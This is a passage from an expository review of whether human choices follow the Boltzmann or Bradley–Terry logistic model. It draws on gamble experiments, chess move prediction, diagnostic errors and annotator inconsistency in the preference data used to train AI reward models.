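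People also differ in how consistently they choose. In Hey's study, individual inconsistency rates ranged from 1% to 21%. If everyone had faced equally hard choices, the most consistent person would have had about 2.6 times the precision of the least consistent.

The evidence-gathering model from the previous section suggests why precision might depend on difficulty. With a fixed threshold, the model produces the logistic curve with constant precision. But someone who loses patience may lower the threshold as time passes. Hard choices take longest, so they would be made on the least evidence, and precision would be lowest when the options were closest.

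Attention changes how fast evidence builds up. In 2010, Ian Krajbich, Carrie Armel and Antonio Rangel tracked people's eyes as they chose between snacks. In their model, the snack a person is not looking at counts for only about 30% of its value. If one snack is worth 5 and the other 4, evidence moves towards the better snack at a rate of 3.8 while the person looks at it, and towards the worse one at a rate of 2.5 while they look at that one. If they divide their time equally, the average rate is 0.65 in favour of the better snack. If they look at the better snack 60% of the time, the rate roughly doubles, and at 40% it is almost zero. An observer who saw only the choices might attribute all of this variation to differences in precision.

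### Thirteen thousand gambles

Small experiments can show that a model is wrong, but they give little information about how much accuracy it loses on typical choices. The choices13k dataset is large enough to measure that loss. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) reports that the dataset's creators sampled 13,006 gamble problems at random from a much larger set and collected 242,879 judgments on them, with about 16 people per problem. *SimBench* (2025) reports 14,711 participants, all workers in the United States on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In a typical question, one machine has a 95% chance of paying $26 and otherwise takes $1, and the other has a 95% chance of paying $21 and otherwise pays $23. Workers received a tenth of what they won.

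Joshua Peterson and colleagues used these data in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021). They wrote theories of choice as neural networks so a computer could search for the best version of each. In expected utility theory, the simplest serious candidate, a gamble's value is the sum of each prize's utility times its probability, and a softmax converts the values into choice probabilities. In prospect theory, people can also distort the probabilities of prizes. The most accurate model they reported, Mixture of Theories, switches between ways of valuing prizes and probabilities depending on the pair of gambles.

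In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) quote mean squared errors of 0.0204 for the neural version of prospect theory and 0.0113 for Mixture of Theories, which correspond to typical errors of about 14 and 11 points in the predicted percentage. Their own fine-tuned language models had typical errors of about 12 points. Some of the error is unavoidable, because 16 people give only a rough estimate of how a population would choose.

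*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) started from the data rather than a theory, using a program to search for formulas that predicted the choices well without being too complicated. The program rediscovered expected utility theory and then, at about twice the complexity, prospect theory. The most accurate formula it found was slightly more complex than prospect theory and compared the two gambles directly, counting the advantages of each over the other.

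These results fit the logistic curve fairly well and the idea of a fixed reward less well. The theories that Peterson and colleagues compared keep the softmax and improve on expected utility by changing the softmax's inputs. But in the most accurate models, a gamble's value depends on the alternative. Bradley–Terry can't represent this dependence because it gives each option one number for all its comparisons.

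There is still a good case for Bradley–Terry when people choose between two options. It is simple and needs little data, its closest alternative makes almost the same predictions, and cycles seem uncommon outside gambles that researchers designed to produce them. Richer models also require knowing which features people compare. Researchers can list the prizes and chances in a gamble, but they have no such list for a paragraph of advice about a carpet. Without one, a modeller may find it hard to improve on a model that gives each option a single score.

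### Noise and bias

Changing b moves a choice probability closer to 50% or further away, but never across 50%. If people pick the better of two options less than half the time, no value of b can fit their choices. Testing this requires knowing which option is better, which is clear for some pairs of gambles. Suppose one gamble pays $96 with a 90% chance, $14 with a 5% chance and $12 with a 5% chance, while another pays $96 with an 85% chance, $90 with a 5% chance and $12 with a 10% chance. The first is better because it is at least as likely as the second to pay any given amount or more, and more likely for some amounts. But the second can look better at a glance because it has two large prizes and only one small one.

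Michael Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete found in 1998 that most people chose the worse gamble in pairs of this kind. As Bruner points out, people who guessed would be wrong only half the time, so random error alone cannot explain an error rate above half. The error has a consistent direction, which makes it a bias, so asking more people the same question would average out the noise but not the bias.

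By this standard, most of the reversals in Hey's study look like noise, although some people may have been indifferent. Busemeyer's result is also compatible with noise, as long as the amount of noise can differ from pair to pair. The professor has a good reason for each change of mind, so her changes are neither noise nor bias. The fast, predictable cycles are biases, and so are the compromise and attraction effects where they occur. Attention adds noise if people's gaze wanders at random, but it creates a bias if a bright wrapper keeps drawing their eyes to the worse snack, because they will then choose that snack more than half the time.

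Habits of planning can cause biases too. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe someone who crosses a city by taxi without thinking of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which might be faster. An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rational choice over every possible route could conclude that this person enjoys sitting in taxis. Cundy and Filan instead assume that people choose among familiar routines as well as single steps, following the same exponential formula. They tested this on Wikispeedia, a game in which players follow links from one Wikipedia article to another. Their model predicted players' target articles much more accurately than the standard version, which treats every detour as noise.

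## Do experts' mistakes look like random noise?

If expertise only made people more precise, an expert would be a novice with a larger b. Both would value the options the same way, but the expert would pick the best one more often. Chess is a good place to test this idea because players at every level want to win and their Elo ratings measure their skill. Most amateurs are rated between 1000 and 2000, and grandmasters are usually rated above 2500. Chess programs called engines play far better than any human, so their evaluations come close to the true value of each move.

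### A formula for chess moves

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, fitted a formula to the moves of tournament players rated from 1600 to 2700. The engine Rybka 3 scored the legal moves in each position, in units of one pawn. Write δ for how much worse a move is than the best one. In a plain softmax, the odds of the best move over that move are exp(bδ). Regan and Haworth instead use

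$$p_i = p_0^{\,1/y_i}, \qquad y_i = \exp\left(-(\delta_i/s)^c\right)$$

where p₀ is the probability of the best move, and its value makes all the probabilities add up to one. A player with a smaller s notices smaller differences, and one with a larger c is better at avoiding large errors. From 1600 to 2700, the fitted s falls from 0.168 to 0.080 and c rises from 0.436 to 0.513. The weakest group played the engine's first choice 43% of the time and the strongest group 56%.

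Halving s has the same effect as doubling every gap between moves, which is also what doubling b does in a softmax. To a first approximation, then, the fit supports the idea that experts are more precise. But the formula differs from a softmax in several ways. One is that δ uses a logarithmic scale, because players make larger errors when one side is well ahead. Losing a pawn's worth of advantage counts as 0.69 in an even position, but only 0.22 for a player already three pawns behind.

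Large gaps also matter less than a softmax implies. With two moves available and a δ of 0.1, the formula gives a player rated 2700 a 69% chance of picking the better one. At a δ of 0.4 the chance is 83%, whereas a softmax that gave 69% for the smaller gap would give 96%. For a player rated 1600, the formula gives 64% and 73% at the same two gaps. The stronger player's log-odds are 1.4 times the weaker player's at a gap of 0.1 and 1.8 times at a gap of 1.6, so no single ratio of their b values relates the two players.

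The formula also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. At a gap of 0.1, the stronger player's odds of choosing the better move over the worse one are 2.2 to 1. Adding a third move as good as the best raises those odds to 5.1 to 1, ignoring a small correction for ties. Regan and Haworth found that this formula worked better than a softmax, which divides each weight by the total.

### Blunders in solved positions

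Engine scores are only estimates. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, avoided this problem by studying positions with at most six pieces, which computers have solved. They define a blunder as a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They examined 24.6 million decisions by players on an amateur chess server and 880,000 from top international tournaments.

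Suppose a player is k times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. With k at about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players, this rule fits the rise in blunder rate fairly well as blunders make up a larger share of the legal moves. When half the legal moves are blunders, the rule gives a blunder rate of 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the tournament players. The rule is the Boltzmann formula with one reward for every sound move and a lower one for every blunder. It makes the tournament players' b about 1.7 times the amateurs', so on average, greater precision describes their advantage well.

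Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict which of the amateurs' decisions would be blunders, using a sample in which half of them were. Predictions based on features of the position were 75% accurate, compared with 55% for the two players' ratings and 53% for the time left on the clock. Adding ratings and time to the position's features did not improve accuracy. Players rated 2700 blundered more often in positions where 90% of the possible moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did in positions where 30% were.

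That result is weaker evidence against the Boltzmann formula than it may seem, because the formula also predicts more blunders when there are more bad moves to choose from. A stricter test holds constant both the number of legal moves and how many of them are blunders. Under the formula, the only other thing that should matter is whether a blunder loses half a point or a whole one. But Anderson and colleagues could still predict blunders with about 70% accuracy from the opponent's available replies. When a position had only one sound move, players were more likely to blunder if few of those replies would punish the mistake. Players' choices therefore depend on how hard a flaw is to see, even when the move's true value is the same.

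Some positions came up thousands of times, so Anderson and colleagues could also compare players of different ratings in the same position. In several of the most common ones, stronger players blundered more often than weaker players. In each example they show, the player to move had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so giving up the win was not a gamble. Raising b in the Boltzmann formula always lowers the blunder rate, so the stronger players' greater precision cannot explain why they blundered more. Perhaps they had learned a rule of thumb that usually works but fails in those positions. Players had only three minutes each per game, which probably encouraged such shortcuts.

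### Predicting a player's next move

If players followed the Boltzmann formula with the true values of moves as rewards, the best move would be the most probable one at every skill level, so the best guess about any player's next move would be the move a perfect engine would play.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) compared chess engines' moves with those of online players rated from 1100 to 1900. Versions of Stockfish that searched to different depths matched between 33% and 41% of the players' moves. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched up to 46%. The researchers then trained a similar network, Maia, on human games, with a separate version for each band of ratings. Maia's versions matched between 46% and 53%.

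Maia's lead over Leela was about as large when one move was clearly best, so it doesn't come only from knowing which of several equally good moves people usually play. Maia was also better at predicting blunders, which a perfect engine would never choose. Players of similar strength therefore tend to make the same mistakes.

Weakening an engine did not make it play like a weaker person. Every version of Stockfish matched the moves of players rated 1900 more often than those of players rated 1100. The strongest version was usually the best predictor even for fairly weak players. Each version of Maia, by contrast, best predicted players with ratings close to those in its training data.

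Later models are more accurate. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced Maia-3 in *Chessformer*. It predicted 57.1% of moves on a test set of 884,049 positions from fast online games, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia models and 52.0% for Maia-2. The researchers found that accuracy rose substantially when the model also received the previous seven positions. Under the standard model those positions should add almost nothing, since the current one contains nearly everything that determines the best move. *Otter* (2026) reports a similar pattern on different data. A version given only the current position predicted 47.6% of moves, and the full version, which also uses timing and the history of the game, predicted 55.2%.

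The remaining 43% of moves are not all noise either. *Matilda* (2026) reports that adapting Maia to an individual player raised its accuracy by another four or five percentage points, although this took at least 5,000 of that player's games. Some randomness remains, however. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that amateurs don't always play the same move when they meet a position again, which keeps the highest possible accuracy far below 100%.

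### Making the same mistake again

The standard model draws fresh noise at every step, so once we know someone's current situation, their past actions don't help us predict what they will do next. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter who can walk to work by three routes and, four days in a row, takes one that isn't the shortest. If we know that the commuter wants a short walk, the standard model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day.

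Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential formula to whole policies instead:

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp\left(b\, J(\pi)\right)$$

where J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. The person in effect draws one set of habits and keeps it, and an observer learns which set it is by watching. The model also needs a starting assumption about how random each person's habits are, and Laidlaw and Dragan assume they are fairly regular. Suppose there are only two routes, equally good, and the commuter takes route A four times. With their setting, the probability of route A on the fifth day is 95%. The standard model leaves it at 50%.

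They tested the model on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game. In all three kitchens tested, the standard Boltzmann model predicted players' actions no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as a network trained on other people's games, though it had used no human data before it was given a player's actions. Sometimes a player took the same poor action every time a situation came up, and the new model adapted to this while the standard one kept predicting a different action. These players were not experts, but such a habit could also survive years of practice.

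Regan and Haworth's chess formula also treats successive moves as independent, although they acknowledge that players often follow a plan over several moves. This assumption has little effect on estimates of average skill, but it makes a 40-move game look like 40 separate pieces of evidence.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

Limited planning is one possible cause of consistent mistakes. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one. It goes to the orange star when the path there is easy to find and settles for the blue one when the path is hard to find, even if that path isn't any longer. The Boltzmann formula can't explain this difference because it includes the value of each option but not the effort needed to work out that value.

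Jacob and colleagues instead assume that people run a planning procedure and stop after some number of steps. They estimate that number, the planning budget, from people's choices. In mazes, their model predicted 44% of actions, against 20% for a Boltzmann model. But the agents in the mazes were simulated and planned exactly as the model assumes, so this result shows only that the method can recover a planning limit where one exists.

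The evidence from human chess games is more relevant but much less striking. The planning model predicted 44.2% of moves. A rival model that kept the amount of search fixed and varied how strongly it relied on a player's first instincts predicted 43.8%, and a model with no search predicted 42.1%. The rival was not a plain Boltzmann model, so the comparison doesn't directly test planning against noise. The estimated planning budgets do make sense, however, since they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available.

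Regan and Haworth also noticed that when Rybka rated several moves as equally good, players chose the first on its list more often than the others, which fits this account. They speculate that this move had looked better earliest in the engine's search. If so, players were responding to a difference that deeper analysis would have removed.

Limiting search depth isn't enough by itself to make a model play like a person, since the weakened versions of Stockfish had a depth limit too and still resembled people poorly. Jacob and colleagues' chess model also learned from human games which moves come to mind and how promising a position looks. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* similarly models experts as searching deeper and judging positions in a more sophisticated way than newcomers. Its expert model still uses a softmax, but only to decide which lines of play to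 explore, so noise and limited planning can operate together.

### Errors that doctors share

Some of the inconsistency in doctors' diagnoses looks like noise. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had diagnosed six months earlier. They agreed with their earlier diagnosis in 92% of cases of invasive cancer, but in only 53% of cases of a benign condition with abnormal cells. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* lists similar findings from fields such as forensics and weather forecasting.

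Other errors recur from one doctor to the next. *Incidental Malignancies in the Emergency Department* describes nine cancers that emergency doctors had missed on CT scans. When ten physicians examined the scans, each found between two and four of the cancers, and at least half found only two. A majority vote of the ten would therefore have missed at least five. The study is small, but it illustrates why adding experts may not help when the case itself is hard.

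In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) studied how doctors decide which patients to test for heart attacks. Doctors tested some patients too readily and failed to test others who needed it, a combination that financial incentives can't easily explain. Some evidence in the paper suggests that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to striking symptoms such as chest pain. A doctor who applied that model more reliably would make the same errors more often.

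### Using expert data

Expert choices are still better evidence than novice choices on average, as the blunder rates show. The risk is in giving them a large b and treating them all as independent. Suppose a model gives an expert a 95% chance of picking the better of two options. If three experts pick the same option, multiplying the odds gives almost 7,000 to 1 that it is better. But if all three relied on the same faulty rule, the second and third choices added no evidence, and the odds should be 19 to 1 at most.

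Comparing experts' choices with known answers, where these exist, would reveal mistakes that experts make consistently. Asking each expert the same question twice would not, because someone who repeats a mistake looks precise. The chess results also suggest that developers may gain more by estimating how difficult each comparison is than by giving extra weight to annotators with better credentials.

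In a model with a large b, an expert's demonstrated action counts as strong evidence that the expert preferred it to every available alternative. But a chess player who misses a winning sacrifice may never have considered it, so the move they played is not strong evidence that they preferred it to the sacrifice.

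## Do the comparisons used to train AI fit the model?

Researchers can check people's choices between gambles against the known prizes, and their chess moves against near-perfect engine scores. Most comparisons used to train AI have no such standard to check against. Clips of behaviour in a simulated task are an exception, because researchers can set the reward themselves and teach it to the people who compare the clips.

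### Clips of a delivery van

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, did this with a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Each move cost a dollar or two depending on the road surface, reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep lost $50. Each participant learned the rules, drove the van in practice rounds and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers discarded data from people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or who preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

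They then tested the two accounts of human comparison introduced with CPL: partial return (the clip's total reward) and regret (the reward lost by not driving optimally). They put each through the same logistic curve, with its own fitted scaling factor, which plays the role of b. On held-out comparisons, the average loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing 50% every time.

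So regret describes these people's choices better than partial return does. Further evidence is that, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more. But the regret model's loss is only about 18% lower than that of guessing, and the partial return model's is about 11% lower. The regret model's loss of 0.57 means that it gave the recorded answer a typical probability of about 57%.

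Some of the remaining loss may be unavoidable. If people split 74 to 26 on every pair, a perfect model would also have a loss of 0.57. Participants could also answer "same", and each of those answers adds at least 0.69 to the total loss, whatever the model predicts. Without repeated judgments of the same pairs, we can't tell how much of the loss comes from people's inconsistency and how much from a wrong model. The comparison also doesn't test the logistic curve, because both accounts use it.

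The regret model, which described people's choices better, helped most when data were scarce. With about 180 or more comparisons, the rewards learned under either model led to near-optimal driving every time. With 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. Knox and colleagues had also collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the partial-return model, which had done worse than random driving without that batch.

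### What annotators think will happen next

The regret model assumes that people can recognize optimal behaviour, and therefore that they know how the task works. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, drop this assumption. They suppose that a person adds the rewards in a clip to their own estimate of the reward still to come from the clip's last state, and they call the total the bootstrapped return.

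The person's estimate may be wrong. Suppose someone thinks that a robot leaving the left edge of a grid will reappear on the right, next to a treasure. They may prefer a clip in which the robot heads left, although the left edge is a dead end. An algorithm that assumes the person judges clips by regret and knows the true layout would infer that the left edge is rewarding in itself. Under the bootstrapped-return model, the algorithm can attribute the preference to the person's mistaken estimate instead of assigning a reward to the left edge.

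The two models can also make different predictions about people whose beliefs are all correct. Suppose a robot loses one point for each step. One clip shows a robot two steps from its goal walking straight there, and another shows a robot ten steps away taking two steps in the right direction. Neither robot makes a mistake, so both clips have zero regret and the regret model predicts an even split. The bootstrapped returns are −2 and −10, so the other model predicts that people will choose the robot that arrives more than 99.9% of the time. People may well judge the robot's choices in some studies and the outcome in others, depending on what the instructions emphasize.

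Marklund and Van Roy tested their method only on simulated people. Two simulated choosers shared a goal on a 5-by-5 grid but held different beliefs about its edges, and the method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons, a lot for 25 squares, to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The choosers were built to follow the logistic curve, so this experiment also doesn't test whether human choices fit it.

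People's choices may also depend on their beliefs about the agent. For example, someone who thinks a car sometimes slips may judge a road along a cliff to be a terrible route, even if it is the best route for a car that never slips. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) therefore replace the optimal advantage in the regret model with the advantage under the policy that the annotator believes the agent will follow.

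They tested the idea with clips from a driving simulator. One group first watched a video of the car obeying traffic laws and safely overtaking a slower car. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Each person then compared 15 pairs of clips, of the same kind for all groups. Every clip showed legal driving, but in one clip of each pair the car drove faster and left less room for error.

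Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers randomly dropped eight of those to leave 46 in each group. People who saw the crashes leaned more towards the cautious clips than people who saw the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crashes has the more cautious average about 66% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

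The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The videos may have changed which answers people felt confident about as well as which clips they preferred, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, under the standard regret model the videos should have no effect, because they change neither the reward nor the quality of the driving in the clips.

Dandekar and colleagues also simulated what happens when the annotator misjudges the agent. They used CPL to train policies for agents that acted at random 0%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, with labels from simulated annotators who assumed one of those four rates. The correct assumption gave the best average result for three of the four agents. The exception was the agent that acted at random 10% of the time, which averaged 3.1 when the annotator assumed it never did so and 1.5 when the annotator assumed the correct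 rate, in a task where reaching the goal earned 200.

### Agreement about chatbot replies

No one can attach a dollar value to each sentence of a chatbot's reply, so researchers usually measure how often people agree. HH-RLHF is a public dataset in which annotators compared replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) cites 63% agreement between the dataset's researchers and its annotators, which is the source of the often-repeated 37% disagreement. When 50 new participants judged pairs from the dataset, they matched the existing labels 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

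As with the 73% agreement rate discussed earlier, very different patterns could produce this one. Each person might pick the better reply about 75% of the time on every pair, or everyone might agree on 26% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. Even a perfect reward model could correctly predict a single new label at most 75% of the time in the first case and 63% in the second. A reward model that is right 70% of the time could be mediocre or about as good as possible.

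The main experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* tested how attached people are to their choices. In 200 trials, the researchers swapped the replies after the participant had chosen, then asked the participant to justify the choice. Some people defended the reply they had rejected. Others reported no swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests that they did have a preference.

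Much of the disagreement between people may be over pairs where they have only a weak preference. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged 120 pairs of replies and could call a tie. After the researchers excluded the person who agreed least with the others, the remaining five had an agreement score of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, they agreed much more, averaging 0.68 on a similar scale.

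Many training datasets don't allow ties, so an annotator who sees no difference between two replies still has to choose one. These forced choices can still fit the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts an even split when two replies are equally good. But they also mean the agreement rate can be low even when annotators share firm preferences on the pairs where they do see a difference.

### The same person, three days later

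People can disagree because their tastes differ or because their own choices are inconsistent. Asking the same person again isolates the inconsistency. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with ten participants from a study in which people compared pairs of chatbot replies to questions they had asked in the past. The ten came back after three days and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier answers.

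| First answer | Same reply preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| Total | 51 of 75 | 68% |

Almost a third of these people's preferences changed within three days, even though they knew their own questions better than any hired annotator could. Some of these changes were probably not reversals, since a move from "slightly better" to "about the same" also counts. In the gambling experiments, people reversed about a quarter of their choices between gambles with similar average payouts, so the two kinds of judgment may be about equally unstable.

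Strong preferences lasted more often than weak ones, as the logistic model predicts if the strength people report reflects the size of the reward gap. But with 29 comparisons in one group and 46 in the other, the 15-point difference could easily be due to chance.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for self-contradiction in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. The data are ratings from 0 to 100, so they are only indirect evidence about pairwise choices. One PRISM annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests differed only in wording, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding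 a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such errors don't average out. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. They take this as evidence against treating inconsistency as symmetric noise around a true value.

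That doesn't show that inconsistent annotators are more tolerant of harm. On a scale that stops at 100, random clicks would pull down the ratings of very dangerous requests and make careless annotators look permissive. But for anyone who trains on the average rating, the distortion is the same whatever its cause.

Ghafouri and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of instability. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and they accept that training on it can be reasonable. Someone who rates a greeting at random has no preference to learn. Someone whose answer changes with the wording or order of the options shows a pattern that a model could learn but shouldn't. A random-utility model such as Bradley–Terry treats all three as the same kind of noise.

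### Why direct tests are rare

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) states that people violate Bradley–Terry in practice, both because their preferences form cycles and because annotators differ. Evidence from gambles supports the claim about cycles in some settings. It is much less clear how often preferences between chatbot replies form cycles, partly because the usual datasets can't be used to detect them.

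A dataset with only two replies to each prompt can't test the model, because whatever share of annotators prefers one reply over the other, some reward gap reproduces it exactly. Comparing every pair of three replies gives three win rates but only two independent reward gaps, which leaves one testable condition. With n replies, there are (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 conditions, or three for four replies and 36 for ten.

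Developers usually report a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, but this doesn't test the curve either. Accuracy measures only how often the preferred reply got the higher score. Doubling every reward gap leaves accuracy unchanged, although it turns a predicted 73% preference into 88%. A developer could test the probabilities by collecting all the pairs with a predicted preference of 73% and checking whether annotators chose the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time. But a flexible network that used Thurstone's normal curve could also pass this test by learning slightly different rewards.

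Cycles are more informative, but most published figures on them for chatbot replies come from AI judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which introduced a large dataset of human preferences between long answers, reports transitivity violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found a rate of 2% in GPT-4o's labels on another dataset, and noted the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. These rates aren't evidence about people, though they matter because AI judges now often replace human annotators.

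A raw cycle rate is also hard to interpret by itself, because noise produces cycles too. In the earlier example that fits Bradley–Terry perfectly, annotators prefer A to B and B to C 73% of the time and A to C 88% of the time. If a different annotator judges each pair once, the three answers will form a cycle about 13% of the time, compared with 25% if annotators chose at random.

A proper test therefore compares the number of observed cycles with the number the model predicts. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for AI models' choices between films. It compares the cycles with those from a judge who tosses a coin and from a judge who follows the fitted Bradley–Terry strengths. It also checks the fitted strengths on pairs held out of the fit. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests several AI models on several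 datasets against a general noise model that doesn't assume the logistic curve. For every combination of AI model and dataset, the preferences were more intransitive than noise could explain.

The same kind of test would work on people, and it need not be expensive. Suppose three chatbots, A, B and C, each answer a thousand prompts, and a different randomly chosen annotator judges each pair of answers once. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A multiply to one, so for every prompt

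$$P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ C)\,P(C \succ A) = P(B \succ A)\,P(C \succ B)\,P(A \succ C)$$

where ≻ means "is preferred to". Cycles in one direction should therefore be as common as cycles in the other, however much the rewards vary between prompts. In the earlier example of a violation, where annotators prefer A to C only 60% of the time, one direction would occur 21% of the time and the other 4%. A thousand prompts would make that obvious. Equal counts would be weaker evidence, because violations in opposite directions on different prompts could cancel out.

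### Three ways to get a 60–40 split

Suppose 60% of the labels for the carpet question favour reply A and 40% favour reply B. Bradley–Terry turns this into a reward gap of 0.41, but the split could have arisen in at least three ways.

If each annotator picks A six times in ten, the choice could be a close one that everyone considers carefully or a clear one that few people consider at all. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) illustrates this ambiguity with a model in which users sometimes click at random. Fully attentive users who favour one chatbot's replies 60% of the time produce the same data as users who would always favour them but are attentive only 20% of the time. The second group picks those replies in the 20% of cases where they are attentive and in half of the other 80%, which also adds up to 60%.

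It may be that 60% of people firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use a 51–49 split to describe the dilemma this creates. A system that always gives the majority's answer disappoints 49% of people every time. One that gives each answer as often as people prefer it disappoints everyone about half the time. Neither problem arises if everyone is close to indifferent.

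Annotators may also share a bias. Suppose they would pick B 60% of the time if they judged only the quality of the advice. If A is longer and its length alone adds 0.81 to its log-odds of being picked, they will pick A 60% of the time instead. Bullet points, a confident tone or familiar phrasing could have the same effect. Whether a preference for length counts as a bias is a matter of judgment, since some users want more detail.

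| Source of the split | Two different people agree | One person repeats their answer | A's share if the replies had equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 52% | 52% | 60% |
| The population is divided | 52% | 100% | 60% |
| Everyone wavers and shares a bias towards length | 52% | 52% | 40% |

With one label per pair, a developer sees only the totals across many similar pairs, and these are 60 clicks for A and 40 for B in every row. Hiring more annotators would make the 60% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which row is correct. Measuring agreement between annotators wouldn't show this either, because two annotators would agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) whether the 60% describes each person or the whole population.

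Asking the same people twice shows whether a population is divided, provided they have forgotten their first answers. If p is a person's chance of picking A, the rate at which people repeat their own answers, minus the rate at which two different people agree, equals twice the variance of p across people. In the divided population described earlier, the variance is 0.24 and the difference is 48 points. If everyone has the same p, both are zero. Both rates must come from the same pairs of replies, so we can't subtract the 63% for HH-RLHF from the 68% for people judging replies to their own questions.

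Recording which annotator gave each label helps even without repeated judgments. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on a reward model's error that separates variation within each rater from variation between raters. More labels from the same people reduce the effect of the first kind, but only more people can reduce the effect of the second. For example, suppose ten people each judge the same pair ten times, and the estimated preference for one option is 60%. If every person wavers, choosing that option 60% of the time, the standard error is about 5 points. If instead 60% of the population always chooses it and the rest never do, the hundred labels contain only ten independent opinions, and the standard error is about 15 points.

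For a fixed number of labels, that bound is smallest when each label comes from a newly drawn rater. Using new raters is a sensible way to learn the average preference of a large population, but it gives a developer almost no repeated judgments from the same rater, and so almost no way to check whether the average describes any individual's preferences.

Cai and Li look for careless users without relying on repeated comparisons. They pair replies from a stronger and a weaker chatbot, use a few dozen expert labels to estimate how often an attentive person should favour the stronger one, and discount users who favour it less often. But, like the earlier method for estimating annotators' relative precision, this one would wrongly classify users as careless if they consistently preferred the weaker chatbot's style.

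Collecting more labels for the same comparison doesn't reveal a bias that labelers share, because the new labels will have it too. To find such a bias, a developer has to vary the suspected feature, for instance by cutting the padding from one reply and asking people to compare the replies again.

Rankings of three or more replies provide information that no number of unlinked pairs can. Raheja and Pochhi report a proof that pairwise labels alone can't identify hidden groups of annotators, and a small example shows why. Suppose half of a population ranks three replies A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone ranked the replies at random. But B is always in the middle in the divided population and only a third of the time in the random one, so one ranking from each person is enough to tell the two populations apart.

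Rankings also allow a rough test of independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the reply someone ranks first is in effect their choice from three. If people choose A over B 60–40 when shown only those two, then under independence they should also rank A first one and a half times as often as B when C is added.

We still can't tell from a ranking whether a mixture of preferences lies between people or within one person. Someone who wants brevity on busy days and detail on quiet ones would produce the same two rankings as the two camps. Researchers would have to ask the same people to rank again on another day to distinguish the two cases.

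## How wrong do inferred rewards become?

A learner that misjudges how people choose may still infer a usable reward, or it may infer one that ranks worse outcomes above better ones. Most research on this concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner watches someone act, such as by steering through a maze, and infers the reward they are pursuing. Preference-based training instead asks people to compare options, such as two replies, but in both cases the learner assumes a formula for how rewards lead to choices and uses it to infer the rewards from the choices.

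### Too much trust in people's precision

Choices reveal only the product of b and the reward gap, so a wrong value of b does no harm if the learner can rescale the rewards to compensate.

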